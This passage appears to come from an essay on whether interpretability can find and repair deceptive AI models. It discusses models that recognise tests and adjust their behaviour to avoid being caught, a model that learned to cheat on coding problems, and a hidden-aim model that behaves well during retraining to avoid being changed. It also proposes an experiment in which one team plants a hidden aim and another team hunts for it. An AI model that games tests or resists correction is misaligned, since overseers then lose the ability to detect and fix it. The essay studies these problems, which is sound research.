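A visible symptom reveals the fault and lets researchers check each step of the repair. The hiring bias was partly hidden, but Karvonen and Marks could expose it by comparing matched resumes, because the models didn't adjust their decisions to avoid getting caught. A model that recognizes tests could make such adjustments, as Sonnet 4.5's results suggest.

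Interpretability can sometimes reveal a problem in a model that shows no symptoms. OpenAI's toxic persona feature helped reveal one in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. But the researchers could recognize the feature because they had already seen its effect in models that misbehaved openly. They would have no such comparison for the first model with a new kind of hidden aim.

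Knowing the right answer mattered most in the multiplication case, where even the correct intermediate results were known. No one can calculate what a model's internal state should be if its aims are good. Developers can reward good behavior instead, but a model that hides its aims already behaves well when it expects someone to check.

When a fault has a narrow cause, developers can remove it without ruining the model. A hiring model, for example, can assess applicants' experience without using their race. Deception may depend on a much larger body of useful knowledge. Segerie notes that a model's awareness of its situation probably includes the date, its location and what its users need, and that removing this knowledge would make the model less competitive. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a model would find ways around its operators with the same abilities it uses for ordinary work.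 If they are right, there may be no separate part to remove. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu suppressed much of the broader misalignment while the model still mostly learned its narrow task, so at least some bad dispositions can be partly separated from other abilities.

Resistance is the condition researchers have studied least in these repairs. Later layers can compensate for an ablated part, but they do so automatically. A model with a hidden aim, by contrast, might behave well during retraining to avoid being changed. Some hidden deception may be impossible to detect with any practical amount of computation. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts this possibility but argues that it has little bearing on real models, because training produces particular kinds of algorithms that are unlikely to be as well hidden as an encrypted message. This is a reasonable answer to the claim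 that detection must fail, but it doesn't show how to repair a deceptive model.

Researchers could test these conditions together by giving a model a hidden aim, training it to pass the usual tests, and asking a second team to find and remove the aim. The first team would then have to check the repair with a detector that the second team had never used, and in situations where pursuing the aim would succeed. A successful repair would be much stronger evidence against the argument than any of the existing cases. If the second team's detector found nothing after the repair but the new detector still found the aim, that would be direct evidence for the third premise.

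Even a success might not persuade Yudkowsky, who predicts in *AGI Ruin* that training against a dangerous behavior in a simplified setting would produce local patches that almost certainly break in a superintelligence. Nanda and colleagues also expect future models to differ in important ways, and warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions. They conclude that researchers should work on the best stand-ins available and keep checking whether these still resemble the real problem.

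Yudkowsky and Soares think the possible cost of being wrong is too high for that. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI developers to OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. OceanGate monitored the hull with sensors, and in July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the readings showed a permanent change in strain. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate could have acted on that reading by stopping the dives, even without knowing how to repair the hull. A diagnosis without a cure can likewise be a reason not to release a model, if developers are willing to stop.
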